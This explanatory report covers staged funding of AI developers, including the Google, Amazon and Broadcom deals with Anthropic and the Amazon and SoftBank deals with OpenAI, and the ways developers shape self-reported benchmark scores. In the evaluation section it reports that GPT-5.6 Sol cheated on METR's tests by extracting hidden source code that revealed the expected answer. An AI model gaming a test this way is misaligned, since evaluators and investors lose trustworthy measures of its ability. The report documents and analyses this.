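# Staged Investor Funding of AI Development: Announced Fixed Review Dates and Privately Chosen Ones

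## Staged funding and the choice of a review date

In staged funding, an investor promises a developer a sum of money, pays part of it at the start and holds back the rest until the developer meets a stated condition. Each held-back part is called a tranche. The condition is often a milestone, an intermediate result that the project must reach before it can be completed, such as a working prototype. Venture capitalists have long paid start-ups this way, and the largest investors in artificial intelligence now do the same with tens of billions of dollars. Such an agreement needs an interim review date, before the project's end, when the investor learns whether the developer has reached the milestone and decides whether to keep paying. The parties can write that date into the contract, or one of them can choose it privately.

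In April 2026 Google agreed to invest $10 billion in cash in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a further $30 billion if Anthropic hits performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). The contracts became public in October, when Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the figures. So three quarters of the money may depend on a figure from Anthropic's own accounts, and Google relies on Anthropic, at least at first, to say when it has hit a target. An auditor can at least check revenue. If the companies had instead chosen a research result, such as a model that can do a certain kind of work unaided, Google might have depended on Anthropic to provide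 the test as well as report the score.

### Why investors pay in stages

The simplest reason to stage funding is that it lets the investor stop. Suppose a project costs $10 million, has an even chance of working and pays $16 million if it does. An investor who provides all the money at the start expects to get back $8 million, an average loss of $2 million. Suppose instead that the investor pays $5 million, learns halfway whether the project will work, and pays the other $5 million only if it will. The investor then has an even chance of losing $5 million or gaining $6 million, an average gain of $500,000. Nobody in this example lies or wastes money, so the improvement comes entirely from learning the outcome before the second payment.

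Developers can also misuse money, and *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) models this temptation. An entrepreneur has an idea, and nobody knows at the start whether it is good or worthless. In each period that the project is funded, it has some chance of succeeding if the idea is good and none if it is worthless, so each period of honest spending without success makes the idea look worse. The entrepreneur controls the money and can divert it to private ends. If she does, she consumes the funds and can also come back for another round, because without any work on the idea there is no new evidence against it. Success ends the funding, so for her to spend the money honestly, her share of the prize has to outweigh all the future funding she gives up by finishing.

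Keeping the entrepreneur honest gets harder the longer the project runs. The investor needs a larger share of a shrinking expected return to break even, and what remains for the entrepreneur eventually becomes too small an incentive. When the investor can watch how she spends the money, the only solution in the model is to slow the funding, in the end to very little. Funding stops earlier than it should whether or not the investor can watch.

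Bergemann and Hege also found that the project is worth more when the investor cannot see how the entrepreneur spends the money. Investors who see the entrepreneur divert it know that the idea is no worse than before, so she can make the same proposal again. Investors who see only a period without success lower their estimate of the idea as if she had spent the money honestly, and after enough such periods they stop paying. Diversion then uses up one of a limited number of rounds. The entrepreneur earns extra from knowing more than her investor, but in the model this costs less than open-ended funding. The gain comes from the entrepreneur's belief that funding will end, rather than from ignorance itself, and Bergemann and Hege note that a long-term contract binding the investor to a course of funding may also help.

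A different danger arises once the investor has paid and cannot get the money back. *Staged Financing* (Neher 1999) argues that the founder cannot credibly promise not to bargain down the investor's claim later. Suppose an investor pays $10 million up front for a claim worth $12 million at completion, and the half-built venture would fetch $1 million without its founder. The founder can threaten to leave unless the investor accepts $4 million, and the investor will accept because the alternative is $1 million. An investor who foresees this refuses to pay at all, and a profitable venture goes unfunded. Paying in rounds eases the problem because the early rounds create collateral for the later ones. A prototype or a set of patents is worth something to the investor even if the founder leaves, which weakens the founder's threat.

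It is less certain how far these worries drive real staging decisions. Peter Witt, of the German business school WHU, studied a sample of German start-ups and found no support for explanations that rest on distrust of founders. Transaction costs mattered, and so did the way staging shifts outside risks, such as a turn in the market, from investors to founders. Small German firms are very different from Google and Anthropic, but the finding is a useful check on a literature that often assumes a dishonest entrepreneur. Even when the entrepreneur is honest, the option to stop has value, every review has transaction costs, and a developer may resist a review date simply because it does not want to carry the risk of a bad market on that day.

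### Why developers want the money to continue

The choice of review date matters because developers generally don't want to stop when their investors do. Senkov (2022), in *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade*, points to a long line of work on founders who want investors to put off stopping, either to enjoy the extra funds or to get one more chance at making the idea succeed. Bergemann and Hege observe that researchers may withhold bad results out of overconfidence as well as calculation.

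Developers are also well placed to act on the wish, because they have the expertise and control access to the laboratory. Senkov mentions the blood-testing company Theranos, where management withheld information about progress from investors, saying that a leak would endanger the technology. His main example is quantum computing. The start-up PsiQuantum raised more than $200 million in 2019 while telling potential investors that it hoped to have a commercially viable machine within five years. Senkov argues that when many investors compete for few capable teams, the start-up proposes the terms on which it will report. An investor must then accept the proposed reporting schedule or forgo the deal.

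### Three meanings of a privately chosen date

With an announced fixed date, both sides know from the day of signing that the investor will get an answer on, say, 1 March. A "privately chosen" date can mean any of three very different arrangements.

The developer may draw the date secretly by lottery at signing. Both sides know the odds, perhaps with each month of the second year equally likely, but only the developer knows the result until the day comes. It cannot change the date after the draw. This arrangement is the least familiar in practice. A developer that writes its own reporting terms could propose it, but in Senkov's model the developer would rather fix the date.

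The investor may draw the review date secretly, as in a surprise inspection. The lottery can be the same as when the developer draws the date, but now the developer does not know the result and behaves differently beforehand. A team that expects a review on 1 March can neglect the project in the autumn and rush to look productive in February. If a review is equally likely every week, the team risks being caught whenever it neglects the project. A developer that holds the secret does not face this pressure, because it knows exactly when it must have something to show.

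Under discretionary reporting, no review date is set, and the developer decides whether and when to report as the project unfolds. The timing of a report is then evidence about the project, whereas a date set at signing arrives however the work is going, so its arrival alone gives the investor no information. A developer with discretion will tend to report when it has good results, so the investor can start to read a long silence as a bad sign. This sign is ambiguous, though, because a developer that has already reached its milestone may have its own reasons to wait.

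Whether the review date should be private therefore depends largely on who is bound by it, what can be verified, and what access the investor has. If the developer can quietly discard its drawn date when it falls at a bad moment, the developer is still choosing when to report. If the developer can claim a milestone it never reached, it will pass a review on any date. And an investor cannot carry out a surprise review without the right to enter the laboratory or run a test.

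### The working concepts

Senkov and several other theorists model progress as a Poisson process, in which the team finishes stages at random but at a constant average rate. The probability that the team finishes its current stage in a short time Δt is λΔt, where λ is the average number of stages finished per year of work. This probability does not depend on how long the team has already been trying.

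An example project has two stages, the milestone and then completion, and the team finishes stages at an average rate λ of one a year. A result that takes more than three years is worthless because, say, a rival has reached the market. The probability that the team still lacks its milestone after t years is e^(−λt), or 37 per cent after one year and 14 per cent after two. The probability that it has finished both stages within t years is 1 − e^(−λt) − λt·e^(−λt), or 80 per cent at three years. With one year left, a team that has just reached its milestone has a 63 per cent chance of finishing in time and a team still without it has a 26 per cent chance, but an investor who cannot tell them apart will pay both.

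The constant rate keeps the calculations short, but it is a strong assumption. It implies that a year of failure doesn't change a team's chance of success next month, which rules out teams that are close to succeeding or hopelessly stuck.

Senkov measures how attractive such a project is to the investor with the cost-benefit ratio κ = c/(vλ), where c is the yearly funding cost, v is the payoff from a completed project and λ is the rate at which the team finishes stages. A higher κ means a less attractive project. If funding costs $47 million a year, completion pays $100 million and the team finishes stages at a rate of one a year, κ is 0.47.

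The investor in this example will fund the project only if it expects to do at least as well as by walking away, a condition economists call the participation constraint. An investor who paid for all three years without receiving any reports would spend $141 million for an 80 per cent chance of $100 million. Funding the project for a shorter period without reports would also lose money on average. The developer therefore has to offer reports of some kind to get any funding.

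The diversion problem that Bergemann and Hege studied is a case of moral hazard, in which one party can misuse money or reduce its effort without the other seeing it. For example, an investor might pay for computing time to train one model while the developer uses it to train another. The investor might notice only that the work seems slow.

Commitment means being bound in advance to a rule, even if breaking it later would be advantageous. Suppose a contract ends the funding on 30 June if the developer has not reached a milestone, but the project still looks promising on 1 July and the investor waives the rule and keeps paying. A developer that expected this waiver had little reason to worry about the deadline. Waivers also happen in very large deals. Amazon promised OpenAI $35 billion, on top of an initial $15 billion, if certain conditions were met. According to 张, in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*,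 Amazon had paid all of it by August 2026, although neither reported condition had been met. Commitment can also bind only one party. Senkov's investor can stop funding on any day, while his developer must keep to the reporting terms it announced at the start.

Finally, a report is verifiable if an outsider can check it against evidence, such as audited revenue. A developer's assurance that a breakthrough is a few months off is unverifiable. Bergemann and Hege call an intermediate case "observable, but not verifiable". For example, an investor who spends every week in the laboratory may see that the team is idle but be unable to prove it in court. In Senkov's model, the developer can stay silent or report late but does not fake evidence, because the legal cost would be prohibitive. Results that rest on this assumption may not hold where a developer can distort its own test scores at little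 risk.

### The order of the decisions

Someone drafting a review clause should choose the date last, even though it is the easiest part to write. The drafter first has to decide what result releases the money, because a revenue figure, a finished prototype and a model's test score become available at different times, and a developer can evade them in different ways. The drafter then has to decide who measures the result. If the developer designs the test, runs it and reports the score, a well-chosen date does little to protect the investor.

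Next, the drafter needs to settle honestly who is bound. An investor that is also the developer's supplier, or that has already put in $10 billion, may find it very hard to stop paying, regardless of what the contract says. The drafter then needs to establish what an outsider can check, and whether the investor has the access and expertise to check it.

With those answers, the drafter can choose between an announced fixed date, a date that one side draws privately and no date, and can decide how early a fixed date should fall. In the example with one stage a year, a review after one month would find 92 per cent of teams without their milestone, though most of them would still have a good chance of finishing in time. A review one month before the three-year limit would distinguish far better between teams that will finish and teams that won't, but it could save the investor only one month's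 funding.

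## What releases the money in AI funding deals

A staged AI deal is usually announced as two sums, one the investor pays now and a larger one it promises for later. To judge the promise, readers need to know what triggers the later payment, who certifies that the trigger has been met, the deadline for meeting it, and what happens if it is missed. It also helps to know what the investor sells to the developer, because many of the largest investors in AI companies also supply their chips and data centres. In most deals, the parties leave several of these details undisclosed. This section starts with Anthropic because its financing contracts are public.

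### Google's $30 billion

After news of Google's investment broke in April 2026, ITPro's *Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic* noted that Anthropic had not explained the deal's "performance targets" and that neither company had replied to ITPro's questions. The contracts that Anthropic filed in October showed that the targets are for revenue but left out the amount. According to Rijo, the securities rule that Anthropic cited lets a company leave out confidential information if it is not material. Anthropic has therefore treated the targets behind $30 billion as not material to buyers of its shares. This is plausible because $30 billion is about 3 per cent of the $965 billion valuation in the funding round that Anthropic (2026) announced in May.

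Outsiders cannot tell whether the targets are demanding without knowing the figures. Anthropic grew so fast in 2026 that a target could have gone from ambitious to trivial within months of signing. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, lists Anthropic's run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) as $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion in May.

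"Revenue" also needs a definition. Anthropic booked $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Doubling that gives $32.6 billion a year, well below the run rate Anthropic had announced in May. If Google had set a hypothetical target of $40 billion a year, Anthropic would have met it using the announced run rate but missed it using the doubled half-year figure. Sales through the cloud companies' online marketplaces supplied 48 per cent of the half-year's revenue, and Peterson points to reports that AI companies differ on whether they count such sales before or after the cloud company takes its share. If that share were a fifth, the choice would change Anthropic's total by almost a tenth. Google runs one of these marketplaces, so it can see some of the sales itself.

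The disclosed terms do not specify who certifies the revenue for Google's purposes, any deadline, or what happens if the target is missed, other than that Google keeps its money.

How much of the $30 billion Google has paid is also unclear. EconoTimes describes a March 2026 agreement that lets Google buy up to $10 billion of stock when Anthropic lists, at the price the public pays. Any such purchase reduces what Google can still provide under a linked financing agreement. Anthropic's October filing recorded no purchase. Peterson notes that $15 billion of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May was money that cloud companies had already promised, and Amazon accounts for only $5 billion of that $15 billion. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings, found that Google's parent Alphabet reports a $20 billion commitment involving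 "a private company", which the newsletter takes to be Anthropic. Perhaps Google has already paid $10 billion of the $30 billion, but the May money could equally have been its initial $10 billion.

A limit on ownership may matter as much as the revenue target. Google held about 14 per cent of Anthropic in June, Fortune (2026) reported, and its contract caps the stake at just under 15 per cent. At the May valuation, another $30 billion of stock would be about 3 per cent of the company. Unless the share price rises or new shareholders dilute Google's holding, Google could reach the cap before investing the full amount in shares, even if Anthropic's sales were strong.

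### Amazon's $20 billion

Four days before the Google deal, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later. Channel Post MEA's *Amazon and Anthropic Deepen their Collaboration* reproduced the announcement, which tied the later money to "certain commercial milestones". Journalists naturally took these to be Anthropic's milestones. Verdict, for example, wrote that the money depended on Anthropic meeting commercial targets.

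Amazon's quarterly report, by contrast, indicates that the money becomes available as Amazon itself meets milestones for delivering computing capacity, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. INDmoney, an investment site, also says the remaining money becomes available when compute milestones are met. The contract may contain other tests, but the publicly known one applies to the investor. Anthropic blacked out the units of capacity, so the size of each step is undisclosed.

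In theoretical models of staged funding, the usual worry is that the developer knows how the project is going and the investor doesn't. Here the positions are reversed, because Amazon builds the data centres and installs the chips, so it knows before Anthropic does whether the next step is on schedule. Anthropic can hardly exaggerate that progress to Amazon, and any risk from a late or flattering report falls on Anthropic.

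Delivery also triggers Anthropic's bills. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reported that Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic's filing puts the commitment at at least $110 billion, running to April 2036. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as Amazon delivers that capacity. Delivery of a new block of chips therefore creates a bill for Anthropic and releases money that can help pay it.

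Amazon's promise, unlike Google's, has a known end. Cape Fear Advisors report that the facility expires thirty months after Anthropic lists. If trading began in December 2026, the facility would run until June 2029. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, set out a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would bring Anthropic $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, roughly four times what Amazon has left to provide.

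By the end of June, Amazon had already invested the initial $5 billion and another $5 billion from the $20 billion facility, leaving $15 billion of it. Including the $8 billion it had lent Anthropic in earlier years through convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), its total came to $18 billion.

### Before and after the new money

Reports of the April deals differ on Anthropic's valuation. Business Today's *Google to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, may add $30 billion more* (2026) gives $350 billion for both the Google and Amazon deals, while The Next Web gives $380 billion for Amazon's. Both figures come from Anthropic's $30 billion funding round, completed in February. The company was valued at $350 billion before that investment and $380 billion after it.

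Google and Amazon bought Anthropic shares in April at the February price. Amazon's quarterly report records its first $5 billion as Series G stock, the series that Anthropic sold in February. At that price Anthropic was worth $380 billion, which included the $30 billion it had already received but not the $15 billion that Google and Amazon paid in April.

The price of the later payments matters more. Five weeks after Google's deal, new investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion before counting their own money, more than double the April figure. An investor with the right to pay its held-back money at the old price would have had a strong reason to do so, whether or not Anthropic had met a target. Amazon instead put its next $5 billion into Series H, the stock Anthropic sold in May, and Google's option at the listing is at the public price. Several other instruments convert into shares at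 undisclosed prices.

### Suppliers that also invest

Other investors also sell to the company they fund, as Google and Amazon do. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that part of this investment went into the February round. The companies haven't disclosed what, if anything, releases the rest.

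The sales are much larger than the investments. In *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, Rijo (2026) added up what Anthropic had promised to spend with the three companies by the time it first filed for its listing. An amended filing a week later raised the total from $269 billion to $276 billion.

| Investor | Most it has agreed to invest in the deals described here | Least Anthropic has agreed to spend with it |
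|---|---|---|
| Google | $40 billion | $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | $33 billion | $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $5 billion | $44.9 billion |

Broadcom, which makes chips that Google designed, has gone further and lends Anthropic the rent on equipment that an Anthropic subsidiary leases from it. The subsidiary owes a fee every quarter, and under an agreement from March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of those fees as notes, or IOUs. Rijo quotes a clause under which Anthropic can never draw the money in cash. Anthropic therefore cannot divert it to another project, which leaves little room for the kind of moral hazard that Bergemann and Hege modelled, at least with the funds themselves.

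The Broadcom contract also contains one of the few known penalties in these deals. The notes normally carry interest of 9 per cent a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. The rate is 13 per cent on notes issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Over four years, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.43 billion at the normal rate and $1.67 billion at the higher one. So a breach can make the next round of funding more expensive without ending it. Theoretical models of staged funding often give the investor only two choices, paying or stopping.

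Broadcom told its shareholders that Anthropic's use of some further capacity, due from 2027, depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success", according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. The phrase has no revenue figure or date attached, so it would be a poor trigger for a payment.

These relationships are easy to miss in Anthropic's prospectus because it lists principal owners by voting stock, and the suppliers hold non-voting stock. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the largest relationships fall outside the sections where a reader would look for deals with insiders. The same comparison shows that on 30 September Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. The $15.7 billion difference is larger than the $15 billion Amazon still had to invest under its facility at the end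 of June. Some gap is normal even though both companies carry the notes at fair value, because a holder and an issuer measure from different positions and the fair value of a debt reflects the issuer's own credit. But a contract that releases money based on a financial figure has to specify which party's figure counts.

### OpenAI's conditions

Amazon at first held back $35 billion from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. To receive the money, OpenAI had to either list its shares or achieve a major breakthrough in AI, according to 张, who drew on reporting by the *Financial Times*. The definition of a breakthrough, who would have certified it and the deadline are undisclosed.

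Amazon eventually waived both conditions. It paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the last $21.3 billion soon afterwards, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese news brief on Amazon's quarterly report. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had given it near-exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and Microsoft had considered suing over the Amazon deal. The two companies renegotiated the contract in April, and people familiar with the matter said that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after that. A legal obstacle that the reported conditions did not mention therefore seems to have delayed the money.

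Amazon also stood to gain from waiving the conditions. OpenAI had promised to spend about $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. In *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*, Lee (2026) describes the investment as a way to trade capital for computing demand.

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, set a much clearer condition in 2025. It agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring as a more conventional company by the end of that year. Anyone could check whether the restructuring had happened. OpenAI completed it in October 2025. In February 2026, SoftBank agreed to invest a further $30 billion, at a valuation of $730 billion before new money. Peterson reports no milestone for that investment.

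The chip designers Nvidia and AMD tied their deals with OpenAI to computing capacity, which the industry measures in gigawatts of electrical power. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a portion for each gigawatt of Nvidia systems that OpenAI put into service. The following month AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in steps, as OpenAI's purchases grew from one gigawatt to six. AMD's share price also had to reach certain levels, and OpenAI had to meet technical and commercial milestones for using the chips at scale. The technical milestones concern whether the hardware works in OpenAI's data centres, not what a model can do.

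Microsoft's 2025 agreement with OpenAI did include a capability condition, but it applied to shared revenue, not new investment. OpenAI was to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until OpenAI built artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had done so. It is much harder to agree on a definition of general intelligence than on a date or a sum of money. The companies amended the agreement in April 2026, and the payments now run through 2030 up to a fixed total, as Peterson records.

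### How many payments depend on a capability

The table sorts the conditions by type and lists them as the companies first agreed or announced them. Some deals appear more than once because they combine conditions.

| Trigger | Where it appears | Who can tell whether it has happened | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Google and Anthropic, up to $30 billion | Anthropic first, then its auditors; the certifier for the deal is undisclosed | No confirmed payment |
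| Computing capacity installed | Amazon and Anthropic, up to $20 billion | Amazon first, then Anthropic | Amazon paid $5 billion by June 2026 |
| Computing capacity installed | Nvidia and OpenAI, up to $100 billion; AMD and OpenAI, up to 160 million shares | Both sides | Not covered by the 2025 announcements |
| Rent due on leased chips | Broadcom and Anthropic, up to $42 billion in notes | Both sides | Amount drawn undisclosed |
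| A capability | Amazon and OpenAI, $35 billion, with a listing as the alternative | OpenAI first; the certifier is undisclosed | Amazon paid in full without the breakthrough |
| A corporate event | Amazon and OpenAI, the same $35 billion; Google's option at Anthropic's listing, up to $10 billion | Everyone | Amazon paid without a listing; Google had bought nothing by the October filing |
| A corporate event by a calendar date | SoftBank and OpenAI, up to $20 billion of the 2025 investment | Everyone | OpenAI met the condition |
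| Undisclosed | Microsoft and Anthropic, up to $5 billion; Nvidia and Anthropic, up to $10 billion | Undisclosed | Part went into the February 2026 round |

Only one of these investments, Amazon's in OpenAI, depended on reaching a capability, and a stock-market listing would have released the same money. OpenAI would probably have been the first to know of a breakthrough, but it has not been disclosed whether OpenAI would also have judged if it met the condition. Amazon has now paid, so no investment in the table with a known trigger still depends on a developer reporting a capability that it measures itself. The conditions of Microsoft's and Nvidia's investments in Anthropic are undisclosed and could include such a trigger.

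This seriously limits how far the contracting models apply to the largest AI deals. In Senkov's model, the developer reaches a research milestone out of the investor's sight, and the reporting schedule determines when the investor finds out. A share listing is public, so the investor learns of it without such a schedule. When the milestone is computing capacity, the investor is also the supplier and often knows first. The models fit better where an investor funds research that has no sales yet and no hardware to count, as in the quantum-computing start-ups that Senkov had in mind. They would also fit a future AI contract that paid out on a test result.

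Auditors can check a developer's revenue, but usually well after the developer knows the number, and the run rates that AI companies announce are not audited annual revenue. A developer can also wait for a good month before announcing a run rate. In its May announcement, Anthropic said that its run rate had crossed $47 billion "earlier this month" and gave no day. If a funding contract set a run-rate target without specifying which month's sales to use, the developer would in practice choose its own review date.

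## How developers measure and report their own milestones

A developer-run evaluation is a test of an AI model that the model's developer designs, runs and reports. None of the payments with known triggers in the largest AI deals now depends on such a test, but a research start-up's funding or a future AI contract might. Suppose an investor promises to pay a developer $1 billion once its model scores 90 per cent on a reasoning test. The developer chooses the tasks, the version of the model, the help and computing time the model gets, and what counts as a success. It also chooses when to run the test and when to publish the result. Any of these choices could move the score across the 90 per cent line, even if everything the developer reports is true.

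### Choosing the tasks

Most AI tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on dozens of benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the post lists 99.9 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, it lists 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol. A developer could satisfy a loosely worded funding condition by reporting only a result like the one on ARC-AGI-3.

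The age of the tasks also matters, because old ones may have been in a model's training data. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent on it and Sol 78.5. OpenAI was concerned that the models had been exposed to these tasks in training, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0 per cent and Sol 5.5. The new tasks may also be harder for other reasons, so prior exposure may not explain the whole drop. A reader can check whether the tasks are newer than the model and whether any test in the developer's last report is missing from the current one.

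Naming the benchmark when the contract is signed stops the developer from picking a favourable one later, but benchmarks need repairs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that fixing a flawed benchmark means updating it and rerunning older models, which makes scores harder to compare over time. The version named in a three-year contract may be replaced before the contract ends.

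### Choosing the version of the model

A developer usually has several versions of a model, and each published score can be accurate for one of them even if no single version achieved them all. Readers may assume that all the scores belong to the same version. The best-known exception is Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Meta had earlier denied reports that it inflated the scores.

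Developers may also test a version that customers can't use. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench without its production safeguards, while the version it released refuses to write working attacks. OpenAI disclosed this and had good reason to test the model's full ability, but an investor paying for a product would still want to know which version earned the score. Readers can check whether the report gives one exact model identifier for every result and whether outsiders can run that version.

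### How much help the model gets

A model's score also depends on the software around it, called a harness or scaffold, which controls which tools the model can use and what information it keeps from one step to the next. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, ran Astra with two harnesses. Its standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

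ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's features. Astra would therefore meet a pass mark of 90 per cent at every effort level with OpenAI's features and at none with the standard harness.

OpenAI had made its case for the second setup five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that the standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI argues that these settings match how people use its products. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard setup to keep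 comparisons fair.

Which setup an investor should prefer depends on what the milestone is for. OpenAI's setup is the better guide to what a customer can get from the model. To measure progress since the last payment, though, the investor needs the same setup both times, and OpenAI's launch table did not provide that. A footnote disclosed Astra's harness but not that Sol's 7.8 per cent came from the other one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the like-for-like comparison, 62.7 against 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

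Developers can also let a model work for longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave six models much larger budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. This figure is rough because the sample had only 12 problems and the gains varied widely. Almost doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, added just 0.3 points. An investor therefore can't discount scores by a standard amount to account for extra computing time.

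A careful report includes the harness, the token budget and the number of attempts. Two Stanford researchers looked for such details on one of Astra's hallucination tests and found that OpenAI's technical document did not even give the number of questions.

### Counting a success

Even when both sides agree on the tasks and setup, they still have to decide what counts as a pass. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out the logic of a program without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0 per cent of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. If a clause required "90 per cent of tasks solved" without specifying the number of attempts, the two sides could reasonably disagree about whether Astra had met it.

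Results also depend on how crashed runs are counted. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on a benchmark of general office-style tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 points when runs spoiled by a software fault were left out, and 14 points when they were counted as failures. One scaffold also had different tools, so scaffold design may not account for the whole gap.

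Models sometimes cheat on tests, too. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) found that its estimate of Sol's ability depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. OpenAI also had to approve METR's public summary, so hiring an outside tester does not by itself remove the developer's influence over the report.

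Repeated testing gives the developer a further advantage. Suppose a model's true score is 78 per cent, the pass mark is 80, and results are normally distributed around the true score with a standard deviation of about 2 points. A single run has a 16 per cent chance of passing. Running the test five times and reporting the best result raises that chance to 58 per cent. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes this practice in a simulation of the AI market, where a published score is always the highest so far. This is a plausible assumption about developers, not a finding.

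OpenAI states that its launch scores are "the maximum at any effort". An early draft gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent, which matches ARC Prize's result at the highest effort level. The published score of 99.9 per cent matches the result at a lower level. The average across all six levels was 98.3 per cent, and Astra would have met a pass mark of 99 per cent at one of them. Readers can see this only because ARC Prize published a full list of runs.

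### When to run the test and when to publish

A developer can test privately as often as it likes and report only a passing result. The report's date is then the day the developer chose to announce the result, which may be long after it first passed.

Developers may also change their figures after publishing them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra. The hallucination rate listed for Astra was 4.2 per cent at 2.23 p.m. on 3 September, 2 per cent by 5.20 p.m., and 4.2 per cent again by the next evening. A mathematics score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent, rose to 83, and later returned to 87.8. OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to its best estimates and that most evaluations vary by a few points. An engineer at another company told Forlini that late changes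 are normal.

The reversals, and the edits that favoured Anthropic, make this weak evidence of deliberate inflation. But for part of a day, the page showed a score that would have triggered payment under a contract that paid out on a hallucination rate below 3 per cent. Archived copies exposed the changes. OpenAI attached a public change log to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), which covers its next models. Such a log helps if it includes revised scores.

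Google was late to report its testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro. By early April 2025 the public could use the model, but Google had not published its model card, the document that describes how a developer tested a model. On 2 April Google said that it had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) reported that Google still had not published it a week later. Google then published a six-page model card and promised a fuller report once it made a final version of the model widely available. That August, British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, and to publish its safety reports on a set timeline.

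Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives only one "published or updated" date for each model, which is 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so someone checking the record today could easily miss the delay. OpenAI published no safety report at all for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model "frontier", as Fortune (2025) noted. Loose definitions of "release" or "frontier model" would weaken a duty to report at release.

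### Models that outsiders cannot see

Developers finish models and use them internally before releasing them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay the release of its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). OpenAI's November document has a section on internal use of its new models. Outside testers often work with what is already public, as METR's researchers did in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

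The delay between a model passing a test internally and its public release can mislead an investor who reviews progress on a fixed date. Suppose a model passes the agreed test inside the company on 1 October, the review falls on 1 December and the developer releases the model on 15 January. An investor who relies on public information won't know about the pass at the review and may stop funding a project that has already met its milestone. An investor who accepts internal results avoids that mistake but has to trust a score for a model that nobody outside the company can run.

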